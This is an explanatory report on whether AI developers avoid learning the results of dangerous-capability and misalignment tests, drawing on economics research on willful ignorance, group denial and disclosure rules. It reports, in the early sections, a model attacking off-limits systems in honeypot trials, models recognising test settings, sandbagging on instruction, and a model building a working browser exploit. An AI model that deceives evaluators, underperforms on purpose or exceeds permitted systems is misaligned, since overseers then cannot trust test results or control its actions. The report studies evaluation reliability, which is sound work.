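# Motivated information avoidance in AI developers' dangerous capability testing

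## What is dangerous capability testing, and what counts as avoiding its results?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The companies that develop the most capable models run these tests before release. They also run misalignment tests, which check whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developer or user, for example by deceiving them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results.

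AI developers usually choose the tests, run them and interpret the results themselves. A bad result can delay a release or require costly safeguards, so the developer is best placed to find a danger but also has something to lose by finding it. Economists and psychologists use the term "information avoidance" for declining to learn something one could learn, and they have documented it among patients, investors and managers. It is harder to say whether AI developers do the same, partly because a missing or weak test can have many explanations.

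### What developers measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the practice in detail. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model, and OpenAI published this one when it released the model that September. The company had tested GPT-6 Astra for three dangerous abilities: cyberattack, help with biological and chemical weapons, and acceleration of AI research.

Nobody can safely test directly how much a model would help someone make a weapon, so developers test related knowledge instead. OpenAI reasoned that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would mostly lack hands-on laboratory skill, so it gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory work and how experiments go wrong. One set consists of 322 virology problems from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. An answer counts as correct only if the model selects every true statement and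 no false ones. Thirty-six human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its danger threshold at 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reach, and Astra scored 55.78%.

Cyber tests can be more realistic. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, told it to find and exploit unknown flaws, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the public version's protections. It needed 12 more hours to break the public version.

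Misalignment tests examine how a model tends to behave rather than what it is able to do. A common design is the honeypot, a staged situation in which the model could break a rule and seemingly get away with it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one modelled on a real incident in which AI agents running a hacking test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the off-limits systems in 56% of trials when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none. Developers also use such findings to make broader judgements about risk. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cyber testing had left it less certain.

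### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. This effort, called elicitation, includes prompting, software tools and further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a hacking benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

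Refusals can distort a score just as badly. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and on a test a refusal looks like a wrong answer. On 60 questions about the unwritten know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63.33%, below the danger mark of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%. The true figure presumably lies between the two, since Astra would have got some of the refused questions wrong. But a company that looked only at the raw score would have concluded that the model was below the danger mark. Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse, as OpenAI did in its tests for the most serious biological abilities. A short time limit can also hide an ability. Astra took 29 hours over its first browser attack, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure.

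A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a browser has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor tools, stopped early or set a task unlike the one an attacker would choose. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests put a lower bound on what a model can do but cannot put an upper bound on it, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. They allow that, in principle, a failure is informative if the testers are better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model, since the attacker would fail too.

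OpenAI also calls its evaluations a "lower bound". According to its system card, Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target in tests by Irregular, an outside security company. But OpenAI's own experts, using other targets and a different set-up, obtained working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A reader who saw only Irregular's result might well have underrated the model.

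Showing that a model is free of bad tendencies is even harder. A honeypot can catch misbehaviour, but a model that behaves well in one may have recognised that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use.

### How a score becomes an obligation

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets capability thresholds and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. The company promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews reports on the model's capabilities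 and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject it. A board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was slowing work on the model because it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and it planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Anthropic has also restricted a model after testing it. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic's assessments found the model could give a malicious actor significant help towards a biological weapon.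 The company sells Fable 5 with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, only a few trusted partners get the version without them.

Test scores do not strictly determine a developer's obligations, even when the developer has set thresholds. Astra scored above OpenAI's thresholds for High on three of four biology tests and below on one, and the company classed the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI set the thresholds for its new tests of Critical biological ability after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that setting them was difficult. Astra fell short on all of these tests, and also on an older test that the company had kept, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Anthropic has moved further from fixed thresholds. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of its system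 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the version of its policy adopted in February 2026 gives less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk. Some of these practices are now required by law as well as promised by developers, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's and the European Union's rules.

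A framework also has to specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. OpenAI slowed Astra before it had shown that the model was dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A weak test does a developer little good under that approach because it can't rule out danger, but it can help the developer avoid obligations that begin only once a test has demonstrated danger.

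### When not knowing counts as avoidance

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, sets two conditions for calling a failure to learn "active" avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be unwilling to take it even if it were free.

To avoid information, a developer must know that it is available, but need not know what it will show. A teacher, for example, can know that student ratings exist without knowing whether they are good. A developer that never imagined a danger is therefore not avoiding information about it, even if the oversight was careless. This condition can be awkward to apply to a company, because a tester may know that an experiment with potentially worrying results is possible while the executives who set the budget do not.

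The condition about price is harder to apply. Experimenters can make information free, or even charge people for not looking. Serious capability tests require specialists, computing power and weeks of a release schedule, so a developer that skips one may simply be saving money, which is not avoidance. Golman and colleagues describe the same difficulty with an expensive medical test, which a patient may decline because of the price, fear of the result or both. They add that people can use the cost to justify, to themselves or to others, a decision that had other motives.

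Some evidence can still help distinguish motivated avoidance from concern about cost. Cost is a less likely explanation if a developer turns down a test that someone else offers to pay for, ignores data already on its own servers, or spends freely on equally expensive tests whose results help sell the product. None of this is conclusive. For example, even a test without a fee uses staff time and gives outsiders access to an unreleased model.

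Hiding an unwelcome test result is different from avoiding the test, because a company that avoids the test can truthfully deny having the information. Outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart, since they see no published result in either case.

A model can also produce a low score by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. This misinforms the developer without the developer having chosen it. Astra's accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI instructed it to sandbag. The developer's conduct is in question only if it knows of a workable check for sandbagging and declines to use it.

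Some properties of a model cannot yet be measured. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the field lacks even a theoretical approach to determining whether a model is truly aligned. A developer cannot avoid a result that no available test would produce, but it can decline to help develop such a test, or cite the limits of the science as a reason not to run the tests that do exist.

### The forms avoidance can take

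The simplest way to stay uninformed is not to look. Golman and colleagues also count inattention, biased interpretation, forgetting and self-handicapping, in which people choose tasks that are too easy or too hard to reveal their real ability. The table applies the idea to AI testing with invented examples. Each has an innocent explanation that an investigator would need to rule out.

| Form | Invented example | Innocent explanation |
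|---|---|---|
| No test | A developer lets its model control laboratory robots and never checks whether this helps with making toxins. | Nobody thought of the risk. |
| Weak test | Testers give a model one hour and no tools for a hacking task, while customers run it for days with both. | Earlier results put the model far below the threshold. |
| Narrow scope | A biology test covers known viruses and leaves out the design of new ones, where staff expect the model to be strongest. | No sound test of new designs exists yet. |
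| Test run too late | A six-week study will finish a week after the launch, and managers keep the launch date. | The study overran for technical reasons. |
| Result left uninterpreted | A test produces thousands of transcripts with an odd cluster of near-successes, and nobody has the job of reading them. | The team is short of staff. |
| Result not passed upward | Executives ask for a one-word verdict on each model, so the testers' written doubts never reach them. | Executives need short summaries. |

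A weak test should be treated with particular caution as evidence of avoidance. Developers reasonably use inexpensive, easy tests as a first screen, because a model that fails the easy version of a task will usually fail the hard one. Relying on the screen stops being reasonable when the model comes near the threshold and the developer never runs the full test. It is also ambiguous when a result doesn't reach a company's executives. They are avoiding the result if they arranged not to hear it, but if a subordinate withheld it, the subordinate is concealing it.

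Golman and colleagues, drawing on an account by Rayner, describe a real organisation that stayed uninformed in a similar way. A programme to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast of the United States, judged its success by a computer model that showed the water steadily improving. Water samples showed no discernible change, but little money or attention went to the field measurements that could have confirmed the failure. The case closely resembles that of a developer that relies on a convenient proxy, including in the uncertainty about motive. Field measurements cost money, and the account does not establish that the programme would have refused them if they had been free.

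### Strategic and psychological motives

People avoid information for two broad kinds of reason, strategic and psychological. They have a strategic motive when their reason depends on how others would react to what they know. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who does not poll the members on management's first offer, because a leader who truly does not know how little they would accept can bargain harder. For an AI developer, the others might be a regulator, a court or a customer. People have a psychological motive when the belief itself would be unwelcome because it would make them anxious, spoil a hope or suggest that years of work were a mistake. A company has no feelings, so only the people in it, individually or in groups, can have this second motive.

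Golman and colleagues call the second kind hedonic. Their strategic kind also includes avoiding information to manage one's own future behaviour, as when a diner would rather not know the calories in a cake. For a company, the reactions of outsiders matter more.

In principle, one can tell the two motives apart by asking whether the developer would run the test if nobody outside could ever learn that it had. A developer with a purely strategic motive would run it, because the knowledge would be useful and outsiders couldn't react. People who dreaded the answer would still avoid the test. Real cases mix the two motives. Golman and colleagues point to plausible deniability, which can spare a person self-reproach and also protect against blame or punishment by others. They accept that it could fit either of their own categories, managing oneself or managing other people. An executive who prefers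 not to ask about a test may be guarding against both a lawsuit and a bad conscience, and may not know which matters more.

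## Why do people and groups turn down information they could use?

In laboratory experiments, many people decline to learn something they could use even when no court, regulator or customer is involved. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason affects how to change the behaviour. A clearer question may be enough for people who simply weren't paying attention, but people who stay ignorant to have an excuse may find another way to avoid the facts if the first is blocked.

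### The moral wiggle room experiment

Most of this research builds on an experiment that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) reported in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. They paired people anonymously and let one person in each pair, the dictator, choose between two ways of paying them both. The other person, the recipient, had no say. In the baseline version, option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each of them $5. A dictator could give up $1 to make the recipient $4 better off. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of dictators did so.

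The other version hid one fact. Dictators knew that one of two payoff tables applied, each with a 50% chance, but not which one.

| | If interests conflict | If interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| Option B | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

Dictators could click a button to find out, for free, which table applied. Spiekermann reports that 44% didn't click it, and that 86% of those chose option A. Among dictators who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% chose option A. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, report that in pairs whose interests conflicted, the share of selfish choices rose from 26% in the baseline to 63% when dictators could stay ignorant.

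A generous dictator should click the button, because it is free and the answer might change the right choice. A selfish dictator has no reason to click it, but should also take the $6 in the baseline, and only 26% did. So some people who would have acted fairly with full information seem to have chosen not to have it. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

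Larson and Capra suspected that some people left the button unclicked because clicking takes a little effort and delays the payout, and because people may feel less guilty about failing to click than about actively refusing information. So they gave each dictator two folders, one labelled as revealing the recipient's payoffs and one labelled as hiding them, and required the dictator to open one. They also paid through sealed envelopes, so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% of dictators opened the folder that hid the payoffs, and generous choices in conflict cases fell from 78% to 22%. The experiment had only 54 participants, half of them recipients, so these percentages are rough.

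Researchers now call this behaviour willful ignorance, meaning the avoidance of information about how one's actions affect other people. The largest summary of the evidence, *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), statistically pools 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates of ignorance from 16% to 73% across 14 of the same studies.

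### Is ignorance an excuse?

Vu and colleagues consider their evidence consistent with excuse-seeking: people stay ignorant so that they can act selfishly and still think well of themselves. This is puzzling, because the dictators know that they chose not to look. *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain how ignorance could protect their self-image anyway. In the model, people care about others to different degrees, and most also want to believe that they care. Only completely selfish people make a choice they know will hurt someone, but some moderately caring people also choose not to look, so not looking is weaker evidence of selfishness. It therefore lowers self-respect somewhat, but less than knowingly doing harm, and it avoids the expense of doing the right thing.

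They also ran two experiments that support the idea. In one, some dictators could look before dividing the money and others could look only afterwards. Those who could look first were more likely to stay ignorant, even though anyone who wanted to use the information should have been keener to have it beforehand. The model can explain this because ignorance no longer protects people once they have made the choice. In the other experiment, some people gave up money to remain ignorant, which indifference cannot explain.

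In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) ran six studies with 6,421 participants to measure how much of the avoidance comes from a wish to look unselfish. They kept the original design but added a control version in which the dictator's share of the money went to another participant. The dictator in this version gained nothing from either option and so needed no excuse. A dictator who wanted to appear fair could reveal the payoffs and pick the fair option without losing money.

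In the first study, 67% avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 54% still avoided it when it was not. The wish to look unselfish could therefore account for 13 of the 67 percentage points, or 19% of the avoidance. Across the six studies, this share ranged from 14% to 34%. Raising the payoffs tenfold made little difference, and neither did giving both amounts of money to the chooser.

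Earlier researchers often estimated the role of excuses by subtracting the rate of open selfishness from the rate of avoidance. With that method, the estimated share of avoidance due to excuses in Exley and Kessler's first study would have been 51% instead of 19%. The higher figure is an overestimate because everyone who was confused or careless is counted as looking for an excuse.

Exley and Kessler then tested other reasons people stay ignorant. Some may dislike having to choose between two other people, or may not want to learn that their preferred outcome is unavailable. When the researchers changed the payoffs to remove both problems, avoidance in the control version fell from 54% to 44%. A change to the screen had a much larger effect. In the original design, a person can pick A or B straight away and so skip the information without deciding to. When Exley and Kessler required people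 to say first whether they wanted the information, avoidance in the classic game fell from 65% to 21%. They think laziness, inattention and confusion explain much of this drop.

Grossman and Hua argue that having to choose actively makes ignorance less useful as an excuse. "I said I didn't want to know" sounds worse than "I never asked". This probably explains some of the drop in avoidance with the new screen, but the same change also cut avoidance from 45% to 20% among people who were paying two strangers and had nothing to excuse.

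*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports an experiment in which the same people made several decisions over ten days, so the researchers could compare each person's behaviour across situations. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 23% stayed ignorant of what the charity would get. When they divided it between two charities, 20% stayed ignorant. 13% never looked at the information even when one option was plainly better and involved no sacrifice by anyone.

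In the first situation, about 21% of the decisions to stay ignorant came from people who fully fitted the excuse pattern. These people avoided information only when their own money was at stake, and they chose generously when informed but selfishly when able to stay ignorant. Another 33% came from people who ignored information in every situation, which suggests inattention, and 19% came from people who avoided it whenever they faced a trade-off, whether or not they stood to gain.

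The same researchers call Vu and colleagues' conclusion about motives premature. Vu and colleagues relied partly on the finding that ignorant people choose selfishly more often, but the game's payoffs would produce this whatever the motive. If a dictator doesn't know which table applies, the recipient's expected payoff is $3 from either option. Option A pays the dictator $1 more, so an inattentive person and a calculating one would both choose it.

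*Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, a study of individual and group decisions about climate change, reports some inattention but rejects it as the main explanation for avoidance in its data. Spiekermann raises another possibility, that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know their choice would do harm, and so are not making excuses.

Some people do avoid information to give themselves an excuse, but in the studies that tested this explanation most directly, it accounts for only about a fifth of the avoidance, or a third at most. A high rate of ignorance is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Ignorance can still do as much damage when it isn't deliberate. The recipient is left with $1 whether the dictator never noticed the button or chose not to press it.

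### Fear of the answer

Fear is easier to isolate as a motive when people decline information about themselves. In *Fantasy and Dread*, the economists Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff offered a herpes test to 194 sexually active people between 18 and 25 (Claremont Graduate University, 2014). The researchers drew the participants' blood and taught them about the two types of the virus: type 1, which causes cold sores, and type 2, which affects the genitals and is more feared. The lesson included pictures that Ganguly told Jefferson Public Radio (2014) would make people "really not want to have the disease".

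Participants could then give up $10 to avoid learning their result. Golman and colleagues report that 5% avoided the type 1 result and 16% avoided the type 2 result. Everyone who avoided the type 1 result also avoided the type 2 result.

This is a clearer case of psychological avoidance than the dictator game. Some participants paid to stay uninformed, so saving money cannot explain their choice, and laziness is a poor explanation too. Fear of needles cannot explain it either, because the researchers had already taken the blood. Participants also avoided the result for the worse disease about three times as often as the other result, as one would expect if they dreaded the answer. A strategic motive may still have played a part, because someone who knows they have genital herpes may feel obliged to tell a partner. Most participants did not pay to avoid either result.

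People at risk of HIV sometimes behave similarly. Golman and colleagues describe a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk, in which 18% of those tested never returned for the result. Of those who didn't return, 23% said they were afraid of the result, and the rest had other reasons or gave none. So about 4% of the people tested said fear kept them away.

People can dread learning about their abilities as well as their health. David Eil and Justin Rao gave people partial feedback on an intelligence test or on their looks, then offered them the full result. Those whose early feedback was disappointing were less likely to want the rest, and some paid not to see it. In *Groupthink*, a paper on collective denial, Bénabou (2013) points out that this avoidance disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random. People evidently minded learning of a low rank only when it reflected something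 about them.

People are also keen to hear news they expect to enjoy. In another of Ganguly and Tasoff's experiments, participants could pay to learn the outcome of a lottery early, even though they couldn't use the information. They were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. Investors show both tendencies by checking their portfolios more often in rising markets than in falling ones.

### How denial spreads through a group

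Bénabou's paper explains how being in a group can make it more attractive to deny an unpleasant fact, though one might expect at least one person in an organisation to face it. In his mathematical model, the members of a group work on a joint project and all see the same warning. Each can accept it or put it out of mind. They care about what eventually happens to them, but they also enjoy hope and suffer from dread in the meantime.

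Bénabou's central result is that denial spreads when other people's denial makes the truth worse for me. If my colleagues ignore a warning and carry on with a dangerous project, I will share in the losses. The warning is then worse news for me than if they had all stopped, so I have more reason to disbelieve it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Suppose five colleagues are developing a product, and going ahead takes each of them 1 unit of effort. If the product is sound, each person who goes ahead adds 2 units to what every member eventually receives, so each receives 10 if they all go ahead. If it is unsound, each person who goes ahead subtracts 2 units from everyone, so each can lose 10. At first they believe there is a 90% chance that the product is sound. Then they receive a warning that it is unsound. A unit of hope or dread counts a quarter as much as a unit of real gain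 or loss.

Suppose first that four of the colleagues accept the warning and stop. If the fifth, Maria, accepts it too, she ends up with 0. If she denies it, she looks forward to a gain of 10, and that hope is worth 2.5 to her. But she also spends 1 on effort and eventually loses 2 by going ahead alone, which leaves her at −0.5, so she does better to accept the warning.

If the other four deny the warning, Maria loses 8 because of them whatever she does. If she accepts the warning, she also dreads that loss in the meantime, which takes away another 2, for a total of −10. If she denies it, she loses 1 through effort and eventually loses another 10. In the meantime she hopes for a gain of 8 rather than 10, because she knows that she tends to forget warnings and so keeps a 10% doubt about her optimism. That hope is worth 2, so her total is −9.

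| What the other four do | Maria accepts the warning | Maria denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it and stop | 0 | −0.5 |
| Deny it and go ahead | −10 | −9 |

The team can therefore settle into either realism or denial, and in either case no member gains by changing alone. All five would be much better off as realists. Both outcomes are possible only because the members depend on one another. If Maria worked alone and bore the whole loss of 10 herself, denial would leave her at −8.5 and acceptance at 0.

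Bénabou gives a general condition for a group to be able to go either way. Let q be the initial chance that the project is sound, H its value if it is sound, L its value if it is not, and a the share of each member's outcome that depends on their own action. The condition is

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L).

The left side measures how tempting it is to believe the project is sound, even when other people's behaviour is fixed. The right side measures the losses that other people's denial causes. In Maria's team the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. The outcome also depends on how much people care about hope and dread. With these numbers, both outcomes are possible if a unit of anticipated gain or loss counts for between about 0.19 and 0.30 of a real one. Below that range everyone faces the facts, and above it everyone denies them.

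Optimism does not always spread. If a project is worth pursuing even in bad conditions, colleagues who ignore bad news and keep working make everyone better off. That makes the news less painful, so each person has less need to deny it. Bénabou suggests that the same optimistic temperament can help a young company and endanger an older one that has moved into riskier ventures.

Maria's team already has its warning and has to decide whether to believe it. Bénabou also modeled a case closer to skipping a test, in which people choose whether to become informed at all and are assumed to prefer resolving uncertainty late. If one member's ignorance exposes the others to more risk, the others become more inclined to put off learning the truth too, so ignorance spreads in much the same way as denial.

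Leaders have a particularly strong influence on what others in an organisation believe. A manager's mistakes usually hurt subordinates more than theirs hurt the manager, so subordinates have more reason to adopt the manager's view of reality than the manager has to adopt theirs. Bénabou expects the greatest danger in organisations whose technology is new, complex and usually profitable but carries a small chance of disaster, and whose members cannot easily leave because their skills, pensions or reputations depend on the firm. Such an organisation may benefit from protecting whistleblowers or appointing devil's advocates in advance, because once bad news comes, everyone may want to silence the person who brings it.

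The theory is more developed than the evidence for it. Bénabou draws on investigations of disasters such as the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but he acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market. A later review, *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), still describes research on the psychology of collective beliefs as "nascent". A model in which the same group can either accept or deny the same facts is also hard to test. An investigator would have to know how much people valued hope and rule out the ordinary explanation that they were rewarded for going ahead.

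### Delegation and blame

People in organisations can also hand an awkward decision to somebody else. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber studied this in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010). Participants in their laboratory experiments either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing, so the people who hired the agents got a selfish result without choosing it themselves.

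Delegation can also protect people from punishment. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or pass the choice to another player. The people who lost out could then pay to punish either of them. When the second player chose the unfair division, the losers directed most of their punishment at that player rather than the one who had delegated.

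Neither experiment involved a hidden fact, so they are only indirect evidence about information avoidance. Ignorance can also reduce blame, however. Exley and Kessler cite earlier findings that people judge a selfish act more harshly when the person who did it knew its effects than when that person had avoided learning them. An executive who leaves the choice of tests to a subordinate, and doesn't ask what the subordinate left out, might hope that both the delegation and the ignorance will reduce the blame.

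Giving the facts to an outside adviser may not help if people who want to avoid those facts can choose the adviser. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision*, a research plan published in 2023, describes an experiment by Soraperra and colleagues in which decision makers chose among competing advisers who knew how their decisions would affect others. About a quarter of the decision makers did not want this information and sought out advisers who would suppress it. Competition among the advisers did little to reduce ignorance.

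The same plan describes a more hopeful result from Lind and colleagues. They told dictators that another person might inform them whether or not they wanted the information, and 94% then chose to look for themselves. But 78% looked even without such a person, so there was little avoidance to reduce.

### From the laboratory to the firm

These percentages cannot be used as estimates for companies, since small changes alter them even in the laboratory. In pilot studies for the 2023 plan, the wording and layout of the screen could change the rate of ignorance from almost nothing to a majority. A first full attempt with 116 pairs found no statistically significant rise in selfishness when dictators could stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua list other studies that did not find the effect, including studies in Norway and experiments on donations.

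The stakes are also much smaller in these experiments than in capability testing. A dictator gives up $1, or usually ten cents in Exley and Kessler's online studies. Even when they raised the stakes tenfold, the top payoff was only $6. A bad test result can delay a launch worth far more, which gives a firm a stronger reason to avoid the result, but missing a danger could also cost it more. We can't tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger.

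Inattention probably works differently in a company with a test team. Professional testers are unlikely to overlook a well-known danger the way a hurried participant overlooks a button. A new danger that nobody is responsible for testing is more like the original game, in which people stay ignorant unless they choose to find out. If the comparison holds, requiring a named person to decide whether to run a test, and to record the decision, might reduce avoidance without anyone having to prove a bad motive. But the evidence for this remedy comes from a short online task, and a manager with months to prepare could find reasons to record "no".

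Employees who choose to work on safety testing may also be much more eager to find problems than the managers who make the decisions. Grossman and van der Weele note that people who choose to learn how their actions affect others are more generous, on average, than people who simply receive the information, and similar self-selection may occur among testers. A board could overrule the managers by asking for a missing test, but its members would first have to know that it was missing.

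Dictators in these experiments are anonymous and nobody can sue them, so their behaviour also doesn't show how much the prospect of a trial adds to the wish not to know. Grossman and van der Weele recall that senior executives of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, argued at trial that they had not known of any fraud. They had explicitly told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounting.

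## When does it pay a firm not to know how dangerous its product is?

A company may have reasons to stay ignorant that anonymous participants in laboratory dictator games lack, because courts can punish it and customers can leave. Economists treat a company's decision to test a product as an investment. The test costs money, and it brings a return only if the result changes what the company or its customers do. The return the company expects is the private value of the information. This value can be negative, in which case the company is better off not knowing, even if the test is free.

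### A developer's calculation

Suppose an AI model is worth 100 to its developer. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and a test costing 2 would show for certain whether it is. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer must add safeguards that cost 40 and remove the danger. A dangerous model released without safeguards causes harm of 300. The developer pays a share s of that harm, and other people bear the rest.

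If the developer releases the model untested, the expected harm is 60, of which the developer bears 60s, so it expects to make 100 − 60s. If it tests, it pays 2 for the test and has a 20% chance of paying 40 for safeguards, which is 8 on average, so it expects to make 90. Testing pays only if 90 is more than 100 − 60s, or when s is greater than 1/6.

Society bears all of the harm, whoever pays for it, so it gets 40 without the test and 90 with it. A developer that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm will still skip the test, because it expects to make 94 that way. Adding the safeguards without testing would leave the developer with only 60.

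Most of the deterrent to testing comes from the safeguards that a bad result would trigger, rather than the price of the test. If the test were free, the developer would expect 92 after testing and would still refuse the test if s were below 2/15, or about 13%. Refusing a free test is information avoidance in the strict sense. If s were between 13% and 17%, the developer would accept a free test but wouldn't pay for one.

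Now suppose that the developer pays for none of the harm, but customers pay a premium, b, for a model with a clean result. The chance of a clean result is 80%. A developer that must act on bad news expects 90 + 0.8b if it tests and 100 if it doesn't, so it tests if b exceeds 12.5. If it can hide a bad result and release the model unchanged, it expects 98 + 0.8b from testing, so it tests if b exceeds 2.5. With a premium of 5, for example, the developer tests only if it doesn't have to act on bad news.

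The extra testing makes nobody safer in this example, because a developer that hides the result still releases the dangerous model. If the premium only moves money from customers to the developer, society ends up with 38, the amount it would have had without the test minus the test's cost.

### Why a duty to disclose reduces testing

That example takes the premium as given. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains where such a premium comes from. In its model, each firm sells a different product, which does its buyers an unknown amount of harm, h. A firm can pay k to learn h. Buyers know how harm varies across products but cannot observe it for any one product, so they subtract the harm they expect from what they are willing to pay. The firm's profit, π, therefore falls as buyers expect more harm. The model first assumes that the firm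 is not legally liable for the harm.

If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that learns h must publish it and earns π(h). If a firm doesn't look, buyers assume average harm, E(h), and the firm earns π(E(h)). The private value of information is the difference between what the firm earns on average by looking and what it earns by not looking:

E(π(h)) − π(E(h)).

This is positive because a firm that knows h can set its price accordingly. So if k is low enough, a firm has some reason to test even when it must publish the result.

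If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with bad news can stay silent. Let n be the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. A firm that learns h publishes it only if h is below n, and otherwise says nothing and earns π(n). The value of information is now

E(max[π(h), π(n)]) − π(n).

The gain from looking is higher than under mandatory disclosure for two reasons. A firm with bad news earns π(n) instead of the smaller π(h). A firm that hasn't looked earns less, because buyers suspect it may be hiding something, which makes n larger than E(h).

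One of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples shows the effect, scaled up here to 1,000 customers per firm. The product costs nothing to make and is worth $5 to 900 of the customers and $7 to the other 100. There is a 25% chance that it does $4 of harm and a 75% chance that it does $6. Testing costs half of the firms $200 and the other half $1,000.

| | Firm must disclose | Firm may stay silent |
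|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | $150 | $129 |
| Average profit with a test, before its cost | $325 | $346 |
| Value of the test to the firm | $175 | $218 |
| Does a firm test if the price is $200? | No | Yes |

If a firm must disclose any test results and has not tested its product, buyers expect harm of $5.50, so the firm can sell only to the 100 keenest, at $1.50 each. A good result would let it sell to all 1,000 at $1 each. The chance of that is worth slightly less than the $200 the test costs, but the right to hide a bad result would raise the value of testing above $200.

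A duty to disclose without a duty to test therefore reduces testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure should be compulsory if the government can also control testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules at the time, for example, required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long brake cables last.

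More testing does not always leave society better off. In the table's example, which has no bicycle, voluntary disclosure is slightly better, with a social benefit of about $163 per firm against $150. But when Polinsky and Shavell make the product safer on average, with an 80% chance of the lower harm, the same firms test under either rule. Mandatory disclosure is then better, at $790 against $700, because it warns buyers away from the worse products. Voluntary disclosure helps only by bringing out more good news, which leads people to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. For a dangerous AI model, what happens after bad news matters more, and letting the developer stay silent does little to help with that.

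### Why silence does not give a firm away

Buyers might infer from a firm's silence that its product is bad. The argument for this, which Polinsky and Shavell take from the economist Sanford Grossman, assumes that every firm knows the quality of its own product. Buyers judge each silent firm by the average of the silent group, so the best silent firm gains by disclosing its quality. The next best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst firm is silent.

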